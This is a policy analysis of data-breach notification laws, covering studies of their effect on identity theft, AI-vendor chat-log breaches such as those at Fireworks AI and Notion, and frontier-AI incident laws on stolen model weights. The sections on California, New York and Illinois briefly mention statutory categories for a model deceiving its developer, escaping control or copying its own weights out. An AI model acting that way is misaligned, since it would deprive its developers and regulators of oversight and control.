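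A more serious objection is that officials may prefer secrecy for reasons of their own. In the Teale case, state employees went without a warning for two weeks because the police wanted secrecy, and under California's statute a hold like that could last for months. The SEC's rule handles this better because the Attorney General has to renew the delay, and after the last extension only the SEC can grant more time. A similar limit on secrecy about stolen weights would stop a temporary police request from becoming permanent.

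An authority also has to be a particular office with a duty to act on the report. Naming only "the US government" is enough for a press statement, but it would let a developer claim to have told the government after mentioning a theft to a friendly official. Sullivan argued on appeal that he had told Uber's chief executive about the breach. The court rejected the argument because the law did not support it and because it did not cover everything he had allegedly failed to disclose.

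## Whether notification laws reduce harm

Arguments over notification deadlines assume that notice prevents harm and that earlier notice prevents more. People who learn that their data was stolen can protect themselves, an authority that learns of one break-in can warn other likely targets, and companies that fear having to announce a breach may spend more on preventing one. Most of the research concerns identity theft in the United States, where states adopted notification laws at different times.

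### Before and after the state laws

Because states passed notification laws in different years, researchers can compare a state that has just passed one with a state that has not. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates this with Colorado, which passed its law in 2006, and New Mexico, which had none until 2017. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports fell in Colorado from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people and rose in New Mexico from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented 8 reports per 100,000, which is the actual drop of 3.5 plus the avoided rise of 4.5. That assumption is doubtful when the comparison includes only two states.

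Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, applied the same idea to all 50 states. They used identity theft complaints made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and controlled for income, unemployment, population, credit laws and other consumer fraud. In the manuscript version, they found that adopting a law cut reports by 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). Kesari cites the published figure as 6.1%. When they used the rate per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total reports, the drop was about 4% and only marginally significant. The effect was clearest about a year after adoption, and stricter laws did no better than lenient ones.

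Even a 5.7% reduction in identity theft may be too high an estimate. Thieves also use stolen wallets and post, which notification laws don't affect, and surveys at the time traced only 12% to 35% of identity theft to businesses. In the survey with the lowest figure, 56% of victims did not know the cause. If 35% is right, the laws would have had to prevent about one in six of the thefts they could have influenced, which is a large effect given that many recipients ignore the letters.

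Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, extended the period to 2019. They also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole 15 years. Using Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database, they found no fall in the number of breaches or stolen records linked to the laws.

Romanosky and colleagues had warned against that test. Many firms disclose breaches only when a law forces them to, so a law that prevented some breaches could still seem to increase them. Vaaler and Greenwood got the same result after leaving out breaches that the database had taken from state attorneys general, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They call their findings "precisely estimated nulls". That seems to overstate their precision, since their standard errors are consistent with the laws having cut the number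 of hacks by about a quarter or raised it by about a third.

The laws most likely had a small effect at first, which later became too small to detect. This may be partly because national companies that had to notify their Californian customers also notified customers in other states, before those states had passed their own laws. Researchers cannot settle this with new data, because since 2018 there has been no state without a law to serve as a comparison.

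### Which provisions seem to matter

States have kept amending their laws, so researchers can still study individual provisions. Kesari did this with FTC identity theft reports from 2000 to 2020, comparing each state that added a provision with a "synthetic" state. This is a weighted mix of states without the provision whose reports had followed the same path until then. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the provision was added.

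| Provision | Change in identity theft reports (Kesari) |
|---|---|
| A basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| A duty to notify when a thief takes encrypted data along with the key | −11.5% |
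| No exception for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

These are averages without margins of error, so a difference of two points between rows means little. Victims do not report every theft, and a provision in one state may protect people in another.

The estimate for time limits is probably the least reliable. Before the change, the synthetic states matched the real ones much less well on average for this provision than for any other. Maniff and Sullivan (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used an ordinary regression on data up to 2015 and found the opposite, that time limits were associated with more identity theft. Most of the limits Kesari studied were 45, 60 or 90 days for telling consumers, so the results are almost no evidence on whether to require notice to an authority within 72 hours.

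### What people do with a notice

Most people do not take up the help that companies offer after a breach. Kesari puts the share who accept such offers at 9% to 30%. Romanosky and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted free credit monitoring. In an FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found in 2008 that 77% of respondents were concerned about losing personal information, but only 47% had used free or subsidised monitoring.

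The notification letters may explain some of this, since few of those in a 2007 study listed which data the thief had taken. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate their own risk or stop paying attention after several notices.

But monitoring is only one possible response. Changing a password, for example, takes a minute and isn't counted in any of these figures. Kesari also describes a working paper by Lior Strahilevitz and Lisa Yao Liu, which found that shoppers switched from cards to cash after a local breach announcement and put off some purchases. People evidently react to the news, sometimes in ways that hurt themselves and local shops.

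The state comparisons may also miss some of the benefit, because they count reported thefts and not the money victims lose. Surveys suggest that victims lose less when they discover a fraud sooner. A notice that led someone to check her account and stop a fraud after $200 instead of $2,000 would not change the number of reported thefts.

### The time before anyone knows

The newest figures on detection gaps come from companies that sell security services. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median time from intrusion to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days, and in some intrusions the attackers stayed for nearly 400 days. In 48% of cases, the organisation first heard of the intrusion from someone outside it.

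SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) summarises a survey by IBM and the Ponemon Institute of 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. On average, these organisations took 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it, so Quora's six-month gap was ordinary by comparison.

The two figures differ so much partly because one is a median and the other a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise. The samples differ too. Mandiant sees the organisations that call it in, often because of ransomware, whose operators reveal themselves when they demand money. Neither sample is random, and both firms benefit if customers worry about slow detection.

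A 72-hour deadline covers a small part of the time between a break-in and the report of it. A company at Mandiant's median that used all 72 hours would report 17 days after the break-in, and the deadline would apply only to the last 3. It would apply to 3 days out of 125 in the median espionage case, and 3 out of 186 at IBM's average. The European proposal to allow 96 hours would add one day to each total, so the choice between the two deadlines affects users less than the argument about it suggests.

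The last three days may still matter, because a thief may hold stolen data for months before using it, and nobody can take precautions until someone discovers the theft. But if a law aimed only to shorten exposure, requiring good monitoring would do more than cutting a day from the deadline.

Late detection also makes breach reports less complete. Kutscher notes that organisations commonly keep their system logs for 90 days. An organisation that finds a spy after 122 days may have no record of how the spy got in or what they copied in the first month, however long the law gives it to report.

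### Whether companies fear exposure

According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), disclosure laws are supposed to work mainly by making companies fear for their reputation and sales, and plausibly also by prompting consumers to protect themselves. Romanosky and colleagues treat consumer self-protection as the main mechanism and companies' fear as secondary.

Firms seem to lose little money when a breach damages their reputation. According to research that Romanosky and colleagues review, a company's share price fell by about 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. Another study found that breached firms performed worse overall in the following year, but their sales grew more than those of other firms. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, then a 47% rise in quarterly profits a year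 after disclosing it. Managers could reasonably conclude from such cases that customers soon forget about a breach.

There is some evidence on the other side. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the Samuelson law clinic in Berkeley, which found that firms seemed to be investing in security after the laws came in. In the IBM survey, 64% of organisations said that a breach had led them to spend more on security. That figure does not isolate the duty to report, because a company that has just lost its customer records has reason to buy better locks even if nobody else finds out. (In a follow-up survey, 85% said that awareness of the most capable AI models was pushing them to spend more.)

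Kesari's result on encryption is better evidence that a reporting duty can improve security. The largest fall in the table followed laws that required notice when a thief took both encrypted data and the key. California's legislators expected such a rule to make companies encrypt their data properly more than they expected it to produce extra notices. Kesari did not measure how much companies encrypted, so it is still a guess that better encryption caused the fall. If it did, a duty to report improves security most when a company knows exactly how to avoid having to give notice.

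### What authorities receive

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) estimates that authorities in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom received an average of 443 breach reports a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 over the year, 22% more than the year before. The law firm extrapolated for countries with incomplete figures and left out those that publish none.

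DLA Piper describes the authorities as "inundated" and thinks more attacks, more press coverage and new reporting laws may all have contributed. A year earlier, its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025) recorded a small rise, from 335 reports a day to 363, which the firm took as a likely sign that companies were becoming wary of reporting because of possible fines and claims. Both explanations could be true of different companies. A count of reports cannot show whether companies report too much, because nobody knows how many breaches there were or how many of the reports were useful.

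The evidence for over-reporting is mostly opinion. The Polish law firm KG Legal blames the 72-hour limit for incomplete and premature reports, but gives no figures. *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*, by the law firm King & Spalding, accepts that the volume of reports can be overwhelming but points out that reports of lesser breaches also show authorities where a whole sector is weak. The authorities support the proposal to raise the reporting threshold, which suggests that they get more reports than they can use.

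Duplicate reporting is easier to demonstrate than any reduction in harm. The Council of the European Union quotes a study in which 82% of the organisations surveyed had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five. This supports a common form and a single place to send it, but not telling authorities less.

Nobody seems to have counted how many thin first reports are useless. The GDPR allows for an incomplete first report, so the useful measure would be how often a company fails to complete it, or how often an authority acts before the company does so.

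Kesari found more identity theft in states that required notice even of low-risk breaches, which gives some support to a higher threshold. Kesari doubts that the extra notices caused the difference. A company that can avoid a notice by showing that the risk is low has a reason to investigate properly and to secure its data in advance. But this evidence concerns notices to consumers, and in some states a company that decides not to warn them must still send its assessment to the attorney general.

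The same study gives the best support for requiring companies to notify an authority. Identity theft fell by 9.6% where companies had to notify a state regulator, 7.7% where they had to notify credit reporting agencies, and 5.6% under the basic duty to notify individuals. Kesari infers that it helps to inform bodies with more skill and resources than the average consumer. This is plausible because a credit agency can watch thousands of accounts, while most of their owners throw the letter away. On this evidence, notifying authorities and other intermediaries is more promising than notifying victims alone, and fear of bad publicity is the weakest of the three reasons for a notification law.

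The finding does not show what regulators did with the reports. An attorney general can warn the public but can also investigate and sue, so companies may have been more careful where they had to report to one. None of these studies documents an authority using one company's report to protect another company.

Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit software flaws on average a week before the maker releases a fix, so a report from an early victim may be the only warning others can get. But when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median handover time has fallen from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. A report three days after discovery would not help the victim of such a fast attack, though it could help the next targets of a months-long spying campaign.

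## Stolen chat logs and the companies that hold them

Most research on notification laws measures identity theft, but a stolen chat log can cause other harms too. A series of break-ins at Fireworks AI in the autumn of 2026 tested how notification works when the stolen records are conversations.

### Why conversations differ from customer records

The user decides what to disclose in a chat log, whereas a shop chooses which facts to record about its customers. A doctor or lawyer who hears about an illness or an affair has a professional duty of secrecy and writes down only what the case needs, but a chatbot service may store the whole exchange, including its answers. Those answers may set out a likely diagnosis, or the weak points in the user's legal position, more clearly than the user did.

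Conversations also contain information about many people who never used the service, such as an employee whose absences a manager lists when asking for help with a warning letter. The chatbot company has no address at which to notify these people of a breach.

Chat logs do contain some things that a user can cancel after a warning, such as access keys. In *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer describes how the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its AI programming assistant. On 29 October, Cursor's extension marketplace served a tampered add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code for about 11 hours. Cursor traced the tampering to working credentials in those records. A prompt warning can stop that sort of attack, but it does little for a user who described a miscarriage in a chat.

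### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, many of which build those models into their own products. One was Notion, which makes software for shared documents with a built-in chatbot, Notion AI. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October, and a second followed on 23 and 24 October. The companies themselves supplied nearly all the dates below.

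| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August | The first intrusion begins |
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | The intruder uses the provider's credentials to reach data about Uber's drivers |
| 9 October | Uber's provider warns it; Fireworks publishes its first bulletin (the 10th in some reports) |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder reached its data |
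| 23–24 October | An attack on a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' development machines opens the way to a second intrusion |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruder reached a small dataset, which turns out to hold only invented test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruder may have reached customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms to Notion which data was involved |
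| 9 November | Notion writes to the customers concerned; Fireworks publishes a second bulletin |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |
| 17 November | Fireworks publishes the dates of both intrusions |

The August date, which makes the detection gap 64 days, comes from the last of these updates, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's *Notion AIのチャット記録、委託先Fireworks AIへの不正アクセスで流出 認証情報の変更求める* (2026), a Japanese news report. The intruder reached Uber's data a day after Fireworks found the misuse, so discovery did not immediately end the exposure. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

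Fireworks reported more damage with each update. In October it said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed its customers' models, datasets or the traffic passing through its service. By 9 November it reported the theft of account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, access keys, datasets and incomplete model weights. By 17 November it said the stolen account and billing information covered every account opened before 30 October. Phased notification is supposed to work this way, but a customer that read only the first bulletin would have underestimated the breach for a month.

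### What the thief got from Notion

Notion had stored users' conversations for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI, and had sent them to Fireworks for sorting. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces (each customer's shared area) were affected. In the vast majority of those, the transcripts were "unattributable", meaning no label identified the writer or the workspace. They also left out the results of searches and other tools the chatbot had used.

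The Japanese report describes the full text of both sides of the conversation, including any names, e-mail addresses or access keys that users had typed and any passages the chatbot had quoted from their documents. Removing the labels protects someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula much more than someone who pasted in a signed contract.

Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, so Notion had not expected it to have the transcripts and could not have planned a breach notice for them. Notion learned during the investigation that the systems it used had kept some data anyway. Notion had told its Enterprise customers that most of the models it used offered "zero data retention", though that promise did not cover features such as Insights that need stored conversations. On 4 November, two days before it heard that customers' data might be involved, Notion deleted its data from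 Fireworks' systems. That was a sensible precaution, but Notion then had to work from the copy Fireworks supplied on 8 November.

### Who had to tell whom

When an employee uses Notion AI at work, her employer is normally the controller, Notion is the processor, and Fireworks is the processor's subcontractor. Under the GDPR, Fireworks reports a breach to Notion, Notion reports it to the employer, and only the employer has the 72-hour deadline.

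Fireworks detected the second intrusion on 24 October, the day the intruder reached its development machines, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report. Thirteen days later, it warned Notion that customer data might be involved. Fireworks probably spent part of that time finding out whose data it was, since the intruder had reached tens of thousands of files, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Notion was probably not aware of a personal data breach on 2 November, when the only known loss was invented test data. By 8 November Notion had the dataset, and it wrote to customers the next day.

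If the GDPR applied, an employer that read the e-mail on Monday 9 November had until Thursday 12 November to report the breach, unless it was unlikely to put people at risk. That deadline fell 19 days after Fireworks detected the intrusion, and the law set a fixed limit for only the last three of those days.

The deadline therefore fell on the customer, the company that knew least about the theft. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that each customer had to assess the breach itself, and that Notion's notices did not mention reports to authorities. Fireworks and Notion knew the most about the theft as a whole, but neither had to report it to a supervisory authority for these conversations. Fireworks was, however, the controller for its own account and billing records, so the theft of any that identified people protected by the GDPR would have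 started a separate 72-hour deadline for Fireworks.

### Uber's drivers

Uber's loss came through the same provider, but it involved the kind of record that notification laws were written to cover. The thief took images of driving licences, along with names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber had set up the cloud storage for the provider's work, and its alarms did not go off because the intruder logged in with the provider's valid credentials.

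In GDPR terms, Uber was the controller and the provider was its processor. The provider told Uber on 9 October, three days after Fireworks discovered the misuse. Uber then had to tell the drivers and, in many states, the attorney general.

Whether Uber met California's new 30-day limit depends on when the 30 days began. Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Uber's investigation established on 13 October that the intruder had used the credentials to reach its data. Uber filed on 10 November, 28 days after that but 32 days after the provider's warning. If the warning already made clear that someone had entered Uber's storage, as one news account suggests, the 30 days began then and ended on Sunday 8 November. Uber could answer that the statute allows time to determine the scope of the breach. Either way, Uber disclosed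 this breach much faster than the 2016 theft that Joseph Sullivan concealed.

Uber also had a list of names, so it could easily count the people affected. EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) gives the figures disclosed by state: 1,873 people in Rhode Island, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 3,430 in South Carolina, for a total of 7,870. A few days later, CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reported Uber's national total of 149,346. Notion has published only a share of workspaces, not a number of people.

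### ChatGPT's leak of March 2023

The best-known leak of chat data was accidental. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in an open-source library was showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. ChatGPT writes these titles as short summaries of what the user asked about. The first message of some new conversations may also have been visible.

Four days later OpenAI announced that the same bug might have shown other users the payment details of about 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, e-mail and postal addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a card. OpenAI said it was contacting those subscribers.

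OpenAI was the controller for private users' accounts, so it did not have to wait for another company to report the breach to it. It knew about the titles by 20 March. If it was already reasonably certain then that personal data had leaked, its 72 hours ended on 23 March, the day before its announcement. A public announcement does not replace a report to a supervisory authority.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, referred to the leak when it ordered OpenAI at the end of March to stop processing Italian users' data. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, finding among other things that OpenAI had never notified it of the breach. The other findings concerned the legal basis for training on personal data, the information given to users and the lack of age checks, so the total doesn't show how large a fine for the missing notification alone would be. OpenAI called the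 fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period.

The finding on notification was harder on OpenAI than it looks, because the EDPB changed its guidelines eight days after the leak. A company with its main European office in one country can usually report a cross-border breach to the authority there, but OpenAI had no European office yet. The guidelines require a company without one to notify the authority in every country where affected people live. The EDPB adopted that wording on 28 March 2023. The earlier text had recommended a single report, in the country where the company's legal representative was based. An American company that misread the rules that week would have had some excuse for notifying too few authorities, but not for notifying none.

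A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante's finding still shows how a regulator may treat a leak of chat titles, but it is not a reliable precedent.

The payment details suited breach notification well, because OpenAI could identify the affected users and write to them. The chat titles suited it less well, because their risk was harder to judge. OpenAI could have argued that a risk to anyone was unlikely, since a title such as "Signs of early pregnancy" does no harm when the stranger who sees it doesn't know whose it is. But some titles include a name or an employer, and nobody could have judged the risk properly without reading them.

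### Sixteen days at Mixpanel

A breach at Mixpanel, which measured traffic on OpenAI's website for software developers, affected OpenAI in November 2025. Mixpanel became aware on 9 November that an intruder had exported customer data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and shared the dataset on 25 November. The next day, OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) and wrote to the users concerned.

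The data included names and e-mail addresses but no conversations, so OpenAI could send its notices within a day of seeing the file. If OpenAI was the controller, which seems likely, its 72-hour notification period probably did not start until Mixpanel gave it enough information to be reasonably certain of a breach. Mixpanel was responsible for the 16 days before that, and a processor has no fixed deadline. OpenAI's first public account was incomplete. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, though it said it had notified everyone affected at the same time.

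In both the Mixpanel and Fireworks cases, the vendor took about two weeks to give its customer the decisive information, and the customer then took one to three days to pass it on. This suggests that a fixed deadline for processors would speed up warnings more than a tighter deadline for controllers, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both vendors were investigating an intrusion at the time.

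### Warning people the company cannot identify

Removing names from stored conversations protects users if the conversations are stolen, but it also makes those users harder to warn. Notion could still identify the affected users, even though the conversations may have been anonymous to the thief. According to Cornelißen, the owner of an affected workspace could download a list of the members concerned, with the number of stolen entries for each. Notion must have linked the transcripts back to people somehow, presumably by comparing them with the chat histories it still stored.

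Linking the conversations back to their users created a privacy risk, because owners who had proved that they controlled their company's internet domain could also download the conversations themselves. An employee who had asked the chatbot how to complain about her manager could find that a stranger had stolen the question and that her employer was now reading it. The employer has a reason to look, because as controller it must judge the risk and replace any leaked passwords. Owners without a verified domain could use a less intrusive method, sending members a link through which each person saw only their own data, but this relied on the owner to send the link. Cornelißen, citing comments on the forum Hacker News, reports that Notion did not inform members automatically.

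The comparison works only if the original conversation still exists. If a user had deleted hers but a vendor kept a copy without her name, there would be nothing to compare it with, so the users who take the most care to delete their conversations could be the hardest to warn.

Suppose a developer stores a year of conversations for research, removes the account numbers, destroys the table linking the two, and then loses the conversations in a breach. It could still identify many of the writers by searching the text for names, employers, towns and children. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require this, because a controller that no longer needs to know who people are does not have to acquire or process extra information just to comply with the regulation. Together with Article 34's exception to individual notification where it would take disproportionate effort, this suggests a public announcement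 that gives the dates and the product, so that users can work out whether they are affected.

There are good reasons not to search the logs for users' identities. Staff, or a model working for them, would have to go through private messages that the developer had promised to separate from the people who wrote them. The search would produce a new file of named people and their secrets, which would be more dangerous to lose than the original logs. It would also misidentify some people, so a letter about a miscarriage could reach the wrong woman.

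The argument for searching stolen chat logs for users' identities is that the thief can search them too. A user is in most danger when her conversations identify her, and the developer could use those same conversations to find her. If the developer doesn't search, the thief may know who she is while she is unaware of the theft. A public announcement may never reach her, and she may not remember what she typed a year ago.

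A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by searching for things that need action rather than for people. On 11 November Notion disabled its own access keys that appeared in the transcripts, and the next day it reported other companies' keys to the companies that had issued them. An issuer knows who holds each key and can cancel it, so Notion did not have to identify who had pasted it into a chat. Software could similarly send a standard warning to each e-mail address in the transcripts, saying that it appeared in stolen data, without a person reading the conversation. Some of the addresses would belong to people the user had written about, so the warning could not reveal anything about the context.

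People mentioned in someone else's chats are the hardest to warn properly. If a woman told a chatbot about her former husband's debts, he is a data subject under the GDPR and would be entitled to a notice if the breach put him at high risk. A useful notice would have to specify what had leaked, which would reveal that she had been discussing his debts. Article 34 makes no exception for notices that reveal another person's private information. The developer would probably rely on disproportionate effort and not notify him individually, which would protect her privacy but leave him exposed. The conflict is milder if an employer's staff typed in the details. If a nurse put a patient's history into a chatbot, the hospital already knows the patient and can write to her.

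### The 72-hour report

A developer can still report to the supervisory authority on time. By the third day it can usually give the dates and products involved, a rough count of conversations and whether names were attached, and say if it doesn't know who wrote them. The authority can then press for a public announcement, or question a developer's claim that nobody could be identified. This outside check matters more for chat logs than for a customer database, because the developer's own judgement is harder to trust when nobody has read the text.

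The risk assessment is harder. Most conversations are mundane, so a developer that samples a few hundred could conclude that the risk is low. The danger comes from the small share that contain a diagnosis, a confession or a password, and a large collection will almost certainly include some. For any sizeable theft, assuming a high risk is safer than estimating an average.

The other difficulty is the number of controllers. After the Notion theft, each affected business customer had to decide separately whether to report its own part of the loss. An authority could have received many short reports repeating Notion's e-mail, or none if every customer decided that its part was harmless. The EDPB's guidelines partly solve this by allowing a processor to report on behalf of controllers that have authorised it, although the controllers remain responsible. If its customers had authorised it, Notion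 could have sent a single report on 9 November covering all of them, but this would not have made up for the 13 days that passed before Fireworks warned it about customer data.

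## Which losses of model weights AI incident laws cover

Data-protection law sets out a developer's duties when it loses chat logs, but mostly not when it loses model weights, because the GDPR covers weights only to the extent that they contain personal data. Newer laws regulate the companies that train the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois call these companies frontier developers and require them to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU's AI Act requires a similar group to report "serious incidents". All of these rules address stolen weights in some way, but only a voluntary European code sets a fixed deadline for reporting a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

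### California's injury condition

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The one about theft is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The others are harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage), a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

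The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. For stolen weights, the 15 days start when the developer discovers that the theft has led to an injury. Until then, the theft is not an incident under the statute, even if the developer is sure it happened. The developer may never discover the injury, because a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer can't see it. If a gang used the copy to plan an attack, someone else would have to work out which model the gang had used and tell the developer.

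SB 53 also has a 24-hour rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Read strictly, the rule does not cover a theft that has injured nobody, even if the thief has announced an attack for the next morning, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident. A court might read the rule more generously, but it would have to stretch that definition.

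The injury condition is poorly suited to the harms a thief is most likely to cause. A theft of weights that leads to a single broken arm meets it, but a theft that leads only to thousands of emptied bank accounts does not. Financial damage counts only if it amounts to a catastrophe, which requires more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in an attack or crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Fraud in which a person directs the stolen model would probably fall outside that definition, however large the losses.

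An ordinary theft of model weights is not itself a catastrophe under the law, even though the law counts intangible property and a leading model may be worth more than $1 billion. The model must have done one of the listed things, and in an ordinary theft a person copies the file. The argument for treating the theft as a catastrophe would be stronger if the model had copied itself out. Even then, the developer could not use a fall in its share price to measure the loss, because both California and New York exclude lost equity value, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

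SB 53's requirements for weights apply mostly before a theft. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights. If the developer promises in the framework to tell the authorities about stolen weights, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million, but the law does not require it to make this promise.

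The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company could therefore stay silent about a theft, but telling the public that its models were secure might be a violation. Employees responsible for managing these risks also have some protection. Gluck notes that a California developer may not retaliate against one who tells the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A security manager could use that protection even when the company has no duty to report.

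### New York's two definitions

New York had a broader rule but later dropped it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, included among reportable events the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. A theft was reportable even if it hurt no one, as long as it occurred in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a model's largely autonomous crimes.

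That condition leaves room for argument. The developer of a model that could help with a biological weapon would find it hard to deny that the theft raised the risk. The theft of a weaker model might raise it very little, and the developer would make the first judgement. But the developer would already have the evidence it needed on the day of the theft, from its own safety tests, whereas an injury condition would depend on reports of harm from outside the company.

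Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had proposed California's 15 days, but legislators won back their own 72 hours and the duty to report on a reasonable belief. They did not restore the original definition, so under the amended text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, weight theft is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury", as in California. According to Gluck's comparison, New York requires action "even in the absence of confirmed harm", which was true for stolen weights under the 2025 text but no longer is.

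The 2025 text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, so the broader rule seems to have been in force for about a week. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word and sets the same deadline as New York, 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Carahsoft, a reseller that summarises the law for its government customers, says incident reporting starts on 1 January 2027.

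The shorter deadline does little for stolen weights, as an invented case shows. Suppose a developer confirms on 1 February 2027 that someone has copied its newest model. On 20 May a person is injured in an attack planned with the copy, and on 10 June investigators tell the developer about the link. Its report to California is due on 25 June, 144 days after it confirmed the theft. Reports to New York and Illinois are due on 13 June, after 132 days. The shorter deadline that legislators won makes the report due 12 days sooner, but the definition they gave up would have started the deadline when the theft was confirmed, 129 days earlier.

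The "reasonable belief" standard does not help much either. It lets the 72 hours start before the developer is certain, but the developer still has to believe that a theft has led to an injury, so a strong suspicion that a thief has the weights is not enough.

### What the reports contain and who reads them

The rules differ more in their deadlines, recipients and penalties than in their view of what an incident is.

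| Rule | In force | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Can the public see it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, as passed in 2025 | Replaced in March 2026 | 72 hours from learning of the incident or reasonably believing it | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | The act had no special exemption | $10 million, then $30 million |
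| New York, as amended | From January 2027 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | State emergency agency and attorney general | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |
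| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 5 days for exfiltrated weights, under the Code | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger currently applies in all three states. The state penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but these laws don't let the attorney general fine it for failing to do so.

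A state report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was linked to the company's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. The GDPR's phased notification is stricter, because the controller must still give the authority whatever the first report left out.

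California's emergency office or attorney general can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets, security and public safety. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company that suffers an attack could report it even if the developer responsible does not.

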